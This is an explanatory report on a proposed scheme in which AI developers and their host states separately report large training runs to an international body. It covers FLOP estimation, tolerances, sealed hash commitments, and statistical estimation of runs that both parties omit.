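# Reporting of large AI training runs by both developers and states, as a check on each other

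## What is dual-channel reporting, and does anyone do it for AI?

Dual-channel reporting is a proposed way to track the largest AI training runs, in which the company training a model and the government of the country where the training happens each report the run to one international body, which compares the two reports. Either party may have reasons to leave something out, but the hope is that they will not both leave out the same thing. Some countries use a similar system for oil and mining, where companies report what they paid the state and the state reports what it received. Nobody does this for AI. The international body is hypothetical, and no treaty requires companies or states to report training runs to one.

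### One run, two reports

A training run is the computation that uses data to set an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Where a run begins and ends depends on how a rule defines it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt progress toward superhuman AI. Its broad definition covers pre-training, the first long pass over general data, as well as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any large search over settings that updates the parameters.

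Developers and regulators measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps it takes. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take around a week to perform 10²² FLOP. The same chips would need about twenty years for 10²⁵. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and a developer could lower its reported total by converting low-precision operations into a smaller number of "equivalent" ones. The draft treaty therefore uses the raw count or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

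The reporting threshold is the size above which someone must report a training run. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty gives an estimate of about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, the first being OpenAI's GPT-4, so a register with that threshold would have been short. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, so the register would also miss more models over time. On that trend, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take little more than 10²⁴ in two years, and no one would have to report it. Scher and colleagues would rather set limits by capability, but no one can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, so compute is the available proxy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more cautious, describing limits on run size as an imprecise approach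 that may bring marginal gains in safety.

The developer filing is the report an AI company sends directly to the international body. The state declaration is the report a government sends to the same body about activity under its jurisdiction. No such pair of reports exists for AI, so the following case is illustrative and its numbers are invented.

For example, a company runs 40,000 H100s for 90 days at about 40 per cent of their top speed. Its logs show that the run used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it reports this figure in its developer filing. The government has not seen the logs. It infers from its register of the data centre's chips and the site's electricity records that the chips ran for 90 days, and it guesses that they ran at 45 per cent of top speed. Its state declaration therefore gives 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the body has agreed on a tolerance of 25 per cent, the largest difference it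 treats as a match, the two figures agree. If the state declaration also lists a second run in the same building that is missing from the developer filing, there is a discrepancy, which means a difference beyond the tolerance or a run that only one party reports. The body then compares the two sets of figures to find the cause of each difference, a process called reconciliation.

The example works because the government had its own evidence. Independence is the degree to which the two reports rest on separate evidence and separate interests, and it is easy to lose. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the Commerce Department. If Washington had compiled a state declaration from those reports, it would have matched the companies' own filings as long as each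 company gave the same account to Commerce and to the body, so the match would not have been independent confirmation. Worse, a developer and its state can settle on the same false or incomplete account, which is called joint concealment, and then comparing their reports reveals no discrepancy.

### What a single reporter leaves unchecked

In most arms control, only states make declarations. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supplied lists of their capital ships with the tonnage of each, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons under the START I treaty of 1991. This makes sense for warships and missiles, because the state owns them and knows where they are. Governments also make chemical and nuclear declarations, even where private firms own the plants.

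Large training runs are different in that most happen inside private companies, so a government that declares them is describing somebody else's work. It may not know about a run, or may know only what the company chose to tell it. It may also omit or soften facts to protect a company it favours, a practice called shielding. A body that receives only state declarations has no company report to check them against.

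Declarations by states can still be useful when other checks back them up, as the history of arms control suggests. In the first few years of START I, inspectors made hundreds of visits, and each side watched the other with satellites. The states-only model therefore relies on one account plus inspection, and it is weak where inspection is weak. Software running in a rented data centre is much harder to inspect than a missile silo.

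The European Union has the opposite arrangement, in which companies report and their home governments do not. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which make it a model with systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 then requires the provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can learn this well before training ends, because companies plan their compute in advance. Fine-tuning before release counts toward the cumulative total, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by calling the last stretch of training a separate run.

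Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce this duty. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also designate a model that nobody notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

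These powers make a false notification risky, but they help only once the Commission has grounds for suspicion, which a second report could provide. Currently, the company supplies the compute figure in its notification, and no government sends the Commission a list of training runs to check it against. The Act also governs only models on the EU market, so a model that a company keeps for purely internal use can fall outside it, and it exempts systems built solely for military, defence or national-security purposes. The developer's home government would be well placed to know about training runs for these models and systems.

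Companies can also report voluntarily under the Hiroshima framework, which grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the framework and opened it in February 2025. Developers fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their models and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. The framework does very little to help find hidden training runs, because it asks developers to describe their practices rather than list their runs, and they can choose not to take part.

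### Who files in the main AI proposals

Proposals for international oversight of AI tend to have only one party report, usually the state. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) centers on an International AI Organization, modeled on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, that certifies state jurisdictions, "not firms or AI projects". Domestic regulators set and enforce the rules for companies, and the organization judges whether those regulators meet an international standard. States enforce certification by refusing imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they can also withhold chips from those countries.

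Trager and colleagues kept the organisation from dealing directly with companies because states with leading laboratories fear that an international inspectorate would leak their technology, or that rival states would use it to get at the laboratories' secrets. This is a serious objection to any developer filing. If domestic regulators deal with the companies, the secrets stay in the country. The proposal does include an exception: the organisation could monitor firms directly for states that want it, which would suit countries too small to build their own regulator. But by default oversight goes through the state, so a regulator friendly to the companies could see less than it should.

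A year later, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the lead author, Robert Trager, argued for a channel that starts with the companies. He called for an international reporting regime for AI developers and compute providers, the companies that own data centres and rent out computing power. His argument, which appears in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), was that a developer can evade oversight by spreading one run over several providers in several countries, so that no regulator sees a large model being trained. To use invented numbers again, a run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be split equally among three countries. Each part would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so under a threshold of 10²⁵ each government could honestly declare nothing. Only someone who receives reports from all the sites, or a report from the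 developer on the whole run, would know the total.

Trager also named two difficulties. Compute providers' customers expect confidentiality, so he suggested that providers report only metadata where possible and use privacy-preserving techniques. Countries also have national-security concerns, which may require exceptions. The second difficulty looks harder to measure, since a state that can exempt training runs from reporting can exempt the most important ones.

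*An International Agreement*, the draft treaty from MIRI, also has states file the reports. Article IV requires "Each Party" to report any run above 10²² FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's international body, before the run starts. Parties are states, and their duty covers runs by any company within their jurisdiction. The article places no separate filing duty on the developer. The state must provide all the training code, supervised access to all the training data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the reports would cover runs between the two thresholds.

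Scher and colleagues use inspectors, rather than a second report from the developer, to check what states report. American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and approve each reported run in writing. States must also register every cluster larger than sixteen H100s within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Whistleblowers get protected channels to the Technical Body, so a developer's employee could report to it directly even though the company has no duty to. With inspectors reading the code on site, a separate filing from the company would probably add little about the runs that the state reports. It would add more under a lighter regime without foreign inspectors on site, which states might accept sooner.

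The paper sketches such a regime as a hypothetical step towards the full treaty. The United States and China would notify each other before major training runs and deployments above an agreed size. Once a year, they would also exchange confidential disclosures about their most consequential systems, the hardware behind them, and the location and capacity of their data centres. These too are reports from one state to another, in which developers are only the subject.

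*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a framework in which organisations that use large amounts of compute would first confidentially declare what they do with it. The framework separates checking that the declared uses comply with the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second check is harder, and an account from another source is most useful there, because a company's own declaration can hardly reveal what the company left out.

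None of these proposals requires a developer and its government to report the same run separately so that an international body can compare the two reports, and no other published AI proposal appears to either. Dual-channel reporting would combine a developer filing that resembles the EU's notification duty, a state declaration that resembles Article IV of the MIRI draft, and a practice of matching the two that comes from outside AI. Whether these parts work together is an open question, and most of the evidence on it comes from oil, chemicals, nuclear material and tax.

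### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but on a narrower subject than training runs. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a bilateral channel for incidents. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

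The November talks did not go much further. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged closer coordination against AI's security risks and said the technology must stay under human control. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

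An incident channel is for reporting problems after they happen, while a registry would record training runs whether or not anything went wrong, so a reader could notice if one was missing. Building an incident channel does not commit either government to a registry, and Kratsios's remark suggests that Washington would resist placing an international body between the two governments.

Other governments are more willing. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or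 India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has nevertheless said he wants to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

The call contains no register of training runs either. Still, a body of this kind is the closest current proposal to one that could receive reports from both developers and states, though it would struggle to get the states' reports. American companies that offer their largest models in Europe must already notify the Commission, but a state declaration has to come from the government concerned, and the two governments with jurisdiction over most frontier developers have not signed the call.

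## How would the two reports be compared?

Most parts of a procedure for comparing the two reports already exist. The European Union has rules on what a company must report and how it should count FLOP, and arms-control researchers have worked out how a government can commit to a declaration before anyone reads it. Using these parts, each party would gather its own figures and seal its report. The international body would then open the reports, pair the entries and check whether each pair agrees.

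### Who files what, and when

The company that controls the run would submit the developer filing, whether it owns or rents the chips. The government of the country where the chips are would submit the state declaration, because it can inspect the data centre and obtain the centre's electricity records. If an American company rented a data centre in Norway, for example, Norway would declare the run.

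Both reports need the same six fields, but each party should fill them in from different evidence.

| Field | Where the developer gets it | Where the state can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own records | Licences, compute providers' customer records |
| Site | Its own records or rental contract | Building permits, power connections, inspections |
| Start and end dates | Training logs | Electricity records, compute providers' bills |
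| Type and number of chips | Cluster records | Chip sales, import records, inspections |
| Estimated FLOP | Model size and amount of data, or logs | Chips, their speed and the time they ran |
| Purpose | Its own plans | Licence application, if there is one |

The state knows least about a model's purpose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, points out that a customer who uses tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough has probably carried out a large training run. A government can't tell from this usage what the model is for. The two reports may also name different developers. If one company hires another to train a model, the data centre's contract may name only the contractor, so the form should ask for both companies.

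Developers' reports could follow the EU's existing rule on timing. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, a company should estimate its compute before the main pre-training run starts, so its two weeks to notify the Commission can begin before training does. The company gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains how it made the estimate. Erben and colleagues would have companies notify when they commit chips to the run, which happens between a few days and two weeks before training. A company planning its data centres up to a year ahead can only guess at the total. It knows the total once training ends, but a regulator can no longer stop the run by then.

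Each party could file an opening and a closing report for each run, because some of the state's best evidence, such as the electricity the site used, doesn't exist until the run is under way. The body would compare sites, chips and planned dates in the opening reports, and FLOP in the closing ones.

### Why the state needs its own evidence

As the case of Executive Order 14110 illustrates, a government's report adds no information if it only forwards the developer's own figures. Governments currently have little other evidence to use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the EU, American and British approaches has included an independent technical check on the compute that developers report.

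A government could instead build its declaration from chip sales, power connections, licences and inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and five include monitoring of power consumption. It also reports that Epoch AI, a research group with no legal powers, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips. Epoch was looking only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. A government can also require sellers to name their customers, and it can send inspectors to count the chips.

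Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s use, so a single site with 50,000 would be hard to hide. But a satellite image of the cooling equipment doesn't show what the chips inside are computing.

Compute providers know more, because they bill for the chips and monitor their performance. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use this data to check developers' figures. They caution that simple estimates from it give only an upper limit on the size of a run, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. The data is also less useful when the provider and the developer belong to the same company.

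The hardest number for a state to obtain is utilisation, the share of their top speed that the chips reach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes power meters and network taps that could sit beside the chips and supply independent evidence of their work, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these devices. Until they do, a government must guess the utilisation or ask the developer. If it asks, the comparison is still useful, because the government has its own counts of chips and days. But the declaration should mark any figure that came from the developer, so that the body doesn't treat agreement on that figure as confirmation.

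### Sealing both reports before either is opened

Separate evidence is of little use if one party can read the other's report before filing its own. Suppose a government estimates a run at 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then sees that the developer reported 1.8 × 10²⁶. It may well assume the developer knows better and raise its estimate of utilisation until the figures agree. A developer that sees the state's list first could leave out whatever the state missed.

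A cryptographic hash can prevent this. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single digit produces a different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or make a second file with the same string. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, used hashes to design a declaration for North Korea. The country could commit to a full list of its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations without giving the United States a list of targets. Their design is for one state's declaration, but two reporters could use the same idea:

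1. The developer and the state each write a report and add a long random number to it.
2. By an agreed deadline, each sends the body the hash and nothing else.
3. Once the body has both hashes, each party sends its full report, including the random number.
4. The body hashes the reports itself. If the result differs from the string it received earlier, that party has changed its report.

The random number is needed because the contents of a report are easy to guess. A FLOP figure with two significant digits can take only 90 values between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, and a rival may already know the site and the number of chips. Without the random number, the rival could hash every plausible report until one produced the right string.

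If everyone trusted the body, it could hold two unopened envelopes until the deadline. Hashes are more useful when the parties worry that the body might leak, because it has nothing to leak before the deadline. Philippe and colleagues also suggest that a party sign each new commitment together with the hash of its previous one, so that it can't later disown or rewrite its history. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the same approach elsewhere in arms control, with a state using cryptographically protected declarations to show that some of its missile silos are empty.

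Sealing a report prevents later changes, but it doesn't make the report true or stop a developer and a government from agreeing before the deadline on what to say.

### Pairing the entries

After opening the reports, the body must work out which entries describe the same run. A shared identifier would make this easy, but it is awkward to arrange when the reports are sealed. If the developer picked a code and gave it to the government, the government would learn about the run from the developer.

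*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed records that link a finished model to its training run through start and end times, code, and hashes of the logs and output. These records would help an auditor later, but a government that has never seen the logs couldn't produce the same hash. A better identifier would use facts that both parties can observe. The body could number every large data centre in advance and identify each run by its site number and start date. Because the two parties may date the start a few days apart, the body would pair entries with the same site and overlapping dates, and use the number of chips to distinguish two runs at one site.

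The two reports also need common units. Under the Commission's guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. But precision affects the state's estimate, because a chip typically does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the developer trained in 8-bit and the state assumed 16-bit, the state's total would be half the correct figure at the same utilisation. The chip field should therefore include the number format, even though the state may have to take the developer's word for it.

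The body then compares the figures and sorts each run into one of four groups. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, two FLOP figures match if the lower is at least half the higher.

| Outcome | Developer filing | State declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Differing values | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Developer only | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | No entry |
| State only | No entry | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

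Any result other than a match is a discrepancy. Matching can't find a run that neither party reports, because the run doesn't appear in the table.

### Two honest estimates of the same run

The right tolerance depends on how far apart two honest reports can be. There are two standard ways to estimate training compute, and the developer and the state would probably use different ones.

The developer can work from the model itself. For each token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, the model makes a forward pass to produce its prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. A backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Total compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For an illustrative model with a trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

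6 × 10¹² × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This formula is rough but works well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the developer should count only the active parameters.

The state doesn't know the model's size or how much data it saw, and the developer may regard both as trade secrets. It can instead multiply the number of chips by their top speed, their utilisation and the time they ran. Suppose it counts 50,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, finds that they ran for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and guesses a utilisation of 0.4:

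50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) = 1.73 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The two figures are 4 per cent apart. But if the state guesses a utilisation of 0.3 instead, it gets 1.30 × 10²⁶, which is 28 per cent below the developer's figure, even though both parties are honest and the state has counted every chip correctly. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20 and 60 per cent, so the state's estimate for this run could be anything from 0.86 × 10²⁶ to 2.6 × 10²⁶.

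With a tolerance of 25 per cent, an honest guess of 0.3 would therefore count as a discrepancy. With a tolerance of 30 per cent, the result would depend on which report the body starts from, because the state's figure is 28 per cent below the developer's but the developer's is 39 per cent above the state's. Setting the tolerance as a ratio avoids this.

Two honest reporters using the Commission's margin of error could file figures for the same run that differ by a factor of up to 1.86. A company may use any method if it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. If a run took 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an honest company could therefore report anything from 0.77 × 10²⁶ to 1.43 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

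Real models show a similar spread. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, with a variation of ±0.68, so a twofold gap would not be unusual. The developers of these models had disclosed the necessary details, and a government that has to guess the utilisation would probably estimate less accurately.

A factor of two is therefore about the narrowest tolerance that wouldn't constantly flag honest reports. But a dishonest developer could report 0.9 × 10²⁶ for the run in the example and still be within the tolerance, given the state's figure of 1.73 × 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between a company's own two estimates as implausibly large, and therefore as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold may suit a regulator who can demand the company's documents, but a registry with a tenfold tolerance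 would accept a filing of 1.8 × 10²⁵ for the same run.

The body can check the total more closely by comparing the other fields too. Both parties can count chips and days, so the tolerance for those can be much tighter than for FLOP. A developer that wanted to halve its reported total would have to list 25,000 chips, which the state's count would contradict, or 50 days, which the electricity records would contradict, or claim that its chips ran at 21 per cent of top speed, a poor result for a cluster worth more than a billion dollars. This works only if the developer files its chips and dates along with its total, even when it calculated the total from the model.

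### Runs near the threshold

Near the reporting threshold, a small difference between the estimates can determine whether a party files a report. If the threshold were 1.5 × 10²⁶, the developer in the example would have to report its estimate of 1.8 × 10²⁶, but a state that guessed a utilisation of 0.3 would get 1.30 × 10²⁶ and file nothing. The body would then record a run that only the developer reported, even though the two estimates differ by well under a factor of two.

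One solution is to have both parties report every run above half the threshold, here 0.75 × 10²⁶. If only one party reports a run, the body would treat this as a discrepancy only when the reported figure is above the full threshold. With a tolerance of a factor of two, any estimate that matches a figure above the threshold must itself be above half the threshold, so both parties will have reported the run. The drawback is more paperwork for smaller runs.

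That cost would grow if the threshold stayed fixed while training runs got bigger. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. A registry with the same threshold and a filing floor of half that would include many models far from the frontier.

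### What counts as one run?

A developer and a government can both have perfect data and still disagree because they are counting different things. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the same company counts as part of the same model. A government sees only blocks of chip use. If a company pre-trains a model at one site in spring and improves it at another site in autumn with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, the company may report one total while the government reports two runs. The developer should therefore list each phase on its own line, with a site and dates, so that the body can match each line to the government's report before adding them up.

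Whether later training counts also depends on who does it. A different company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the model in the example, that threshold is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A registry of training runs would do better to ignore this rule and list any run above the filing floor, since a run uses the same chips and electricity whoever owns the original model.

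Synthetic data, meaning training data written by another model, causes a larger mismatch. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company must count the compute it used to generate the data unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes compute spent on discarded data, so if the company generated 100 samples and kept the best 10, all 100 count. Erben and colleagues would leave this compute out when the data is reusable, partly because a company that buys the same data from someone else wouldn't have to count it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so using a trillion-parameter model to write all 30 trillion tokens in the example would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and raise the total from 1.8 × 10²⁶ to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

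Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem, because generating answers to be scored takes up much of the training time. A developer that applies the formula only to the tokens it trained on will leave out this computation, while a state that counts chips and days will include it.

Failed runs also raise the state's figure. The Commission lets companies leave out exploratory research whose only contribution is what the staff learned, and Erben and colleagues would leave out any discarded branch. Suppose the company in the example had trained for 30 days, scrapped the result and started again from scratch. The developer would still report 1.8 × 10²⁶. The state would see 130 days of electricity use and, with a utilisation of 0.4, report 2.25 × 10²⁶. If the company had instead restarted from saved parameters, the first 30 days would have contributed to the final model and both parties should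 count them. Listing abandoned work on a separate line would account for the gap without adding to the model's total.

Erben and colleagues expect that companies could move toward updating a model continuously, rather than in distinct runs with a clear start and end. The two parties could then report what each site did in each quarter, and the body would add up the quarterly figures for each model.

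Runs split across several countries, which Trager warned about, are harder to match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. If the 50,000 chips in the example were split equally among five countries, each share would fall below the filing floor, and the body would have to ask all five governments about the sites the developer had listed.

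By then, though, a government could copy its answer from the question. The design by Philippe and colleagues could prevent this. They arrange the hashes in a tree, so that one published string commits a state to every entry on a long list, and the state can later reveal a single entry without exposing the rest. Their tree for North Korea has a place for every point on a grid of the country, including the empty ones, so the state can also prove that it listed nothing at a given location. In the same way, each government could seal a full list of its data centres' activity every quarter, however small the sites, and open only the entries for the sites that a developer had named. The body could then add up the five figures and compare the sum with the developer's total. If one of the five countries had not joined the agreement, there would be no government figure to compare with the developer's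 figure for that site.

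## What does a match or a mismatch show?

When the two reports match, the international body has some evidence that the developer described that run correctly, but it learns very little about whether the developer reported all its runs. The body can find an omission by comparing reports only when one party lists a run that the other left out.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it lists everything it should. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, learned the importance of completeness from Iraq. Rockwood, formerly of the agency's legal office, recounts in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that for about twenty years inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that states had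 declared. They looked for secret production at those sites, but not elsewhere in the country. In 1991, Iraq was found to have a clandestine weapons programme, and the agency's governing board began to insist that inspectors check for undeclared material too.

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director-general at the time, compared the old approach to searching for a lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to look there. Matching two reports on the same training run has the same weakness, because even a careful comparison covers only a run that somebody has already reported.

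An error in a declared item can still point to an undeclared item. In 1993 Blix told the agency's board about an anomaly that had raised doubts about whether North Korea's first report was complete. Similarly, an AI site's electricity records might show 30 more days of use than the developer's filing accounts for, because the developer left out an abandoned attempt or a second run. But such clues exist only for sites that at least one party has listed.

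Completeness is hard to establish even with inspectors on the ground. According to the IAEA, South Africa cooperated through a long and difficult process that eventually succeeded, whereas North Korea cooperated less as problems surfaced, and the agency could not conclude whether the country's report was complete. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states. For 61 others that had also granted it extra access, it could conclude this only about the declared material. The number of states in the first group was still 75 in the report for 2025, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

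*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the search for undeclared activity into accounting for all use of known data centres and making sure there are no hidden ones. It also argues that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a party that wants to cheat will do so wherever it is least likely to get caught. If the body is good at spotting false FLOP figures but bad at spotting missing runs, a developer with something to hide has reason to leave the run out of its report.

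### How many flagged runs are really misreported?

Even for runs that both parties report, a discrepancy is weak evidence of cheating. Suppose both report the same 100 runs, and the developers have misreported 5 of them. Suppose the comparison finds a discrepancy in 80 per cent of the misreported runs and 30 per cent of the honestly reported ones, since honest estimates of the same run can differ widely. With these invented rates, the body should expect the following results.

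| | Discrepancy | Match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Honest | 28.5 | 66.5 | 95 |
| Total | 32.5 | 67.5 | 100 |

The body would flag 32 or 33 runs, of which only 4, or roughly 12 per cent, would be misreported. The share is this low because honestly reported runs are so much more common. If developers had misreported 20 of the 100 runs, 40 per cent of the flags would be correct, and if they had misreported only 1, fewer than 3 per cent would be.

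A match is stronger evidence that a run was reported correctly than a mismatch is that it was misreported. A match lowers the chance that a given run was misreported from 5 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. If the government had copied every figure from the developer, all 100 runs would match and the chance would still be 5 per cent.

The body could reduce false alarms by widening the tolerance, but it would then miss more misreported runs. If a wider tolerance flagged 10 per cent of honest runs and 50 per cent of misreported ones, the body would have only 12 runs to look into, 2 or 3 of them misreported, but half of the misreported runs would pass as matches. Better evidence avoids this trade-off. If the state could measure utilisation instead of guessing it, and the share of honest runs flagged fell to 5 per cent with no loss of detection, nearly half of all flagged runs would be misreported.

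A discrepancy also doesn't show which party is wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a failure to report can be a clue. A host government or compute provider should notice a violation on its territory or chips sooner than an international body would. If it reports the violation, suspicion falls on the developer, and if it stays silent, it may be complicit. This reasoning is fair for a site with 50,000 chips, which a government could hardly overlook, but much less so for a run spread over several small sites, which the government may not have known about.

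### How often would both omit the same run?

For missing runs, the important number is the chance that both parties omit the same run. Let p_d be the chance that the developer omits a run and p_s the chance that the state does. If the two omissions are independent, the chance of both is p_d × p_s. The UK Statistics Authority's *Adjusting for the dependence bias in the Census 2021 coverage estimation* (2022) likewise defines two counts as independent when the chance that both include a person equals the product of their separate chances.

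In practice, the omissions may well be related. The state may rely on the developer for information, both may overlook small sites, or both may want to hide the same project. The correlation between the omissions, ρ, measures how strongly they go together. It is zero when they are unrelated and positive when a run that one party omits is more likely to be missing from the other report too. The chance that both omit a run is then:

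p_d·p_s + ρ·√(p_d(1 − p_d)·p_s(1 − p_s))

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. An omission is a yes-or-no event, and the standard deviation of such an event with probability p is √(p(1 − p)). The correlation is the amount by which the chance of both omissions exceeds p_d·p_s, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives the formula above.

Suppose the developer omits 20 per cent of runs and the state omits 30 per cent. If the omissions are independent, both miss 6 per cent of runs (0.2 × 0.3). If the correlation ρ between the omissions is 0.5, that share rises by 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.092, so both miss about 15 per cent.

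For example, if developers omit 20 of 100 runs and the state omits 30, the state's declaration would list 14 of the developers' 20 missing runs when the omissions are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, it would list only about 5. The correlation can't go above about 0.76 with these omission rates, because at that point the state omits every run that the developers omit. The state's declaration then reveals none of the developers' missing runs, even though it still lists 70 per cent of all runs.

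Making the two reports more independent can reduce missed runs more than making one of them more thorough. Suppose the government in this example improved its records and halved its omissions to 15 per cent, but the correlation between its omissions and the developer's stayed at 0.5. About 10 per cent of runs would still be missing from both reports. If the government instead omitted 30 per cent of runs, but independently of the developer, only 6 per cent would be missing from both. A body with money for one improvement might therefore do better to help governments find their own evidence than to make them more diligent about collecting evidence from developers.

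On these numbers, a dishonest developer would prefer to omit a run rather than misreport it. In the earlier example, the comparison caught 80 per cent of misreported runs, but with a correlation of 0.5, the state's declaration would expose only 24 per cent of omitted ones.

### Estimating the runs that both reports miss

The body can sometimes estimate how many runs are missing from both reports, using a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. Statisticians call the method dual-system estimation when they apply it to two lists. The United States used it to measure errors in its 1950 census, according to *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and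 dependence structures* (2023).

In an illustrative registry, developers report 40 runs, states report 36, and 30 runs appear on both lists. The states have therefore found 30 of the developers' 40 runs, or 75 per cent. If they found the same share of all runs, their 36 runs are 75 per cent of the total, which gives:

40 × 36 / 30 = 48

| | On the states' list | Not on the states' list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
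| On the developers' list | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not on the developers' list | 6 | 2 (estimated) | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 12 | 48 |

The body has seen 46 different runs, so it would estimate that 2 more are missing from both lists.

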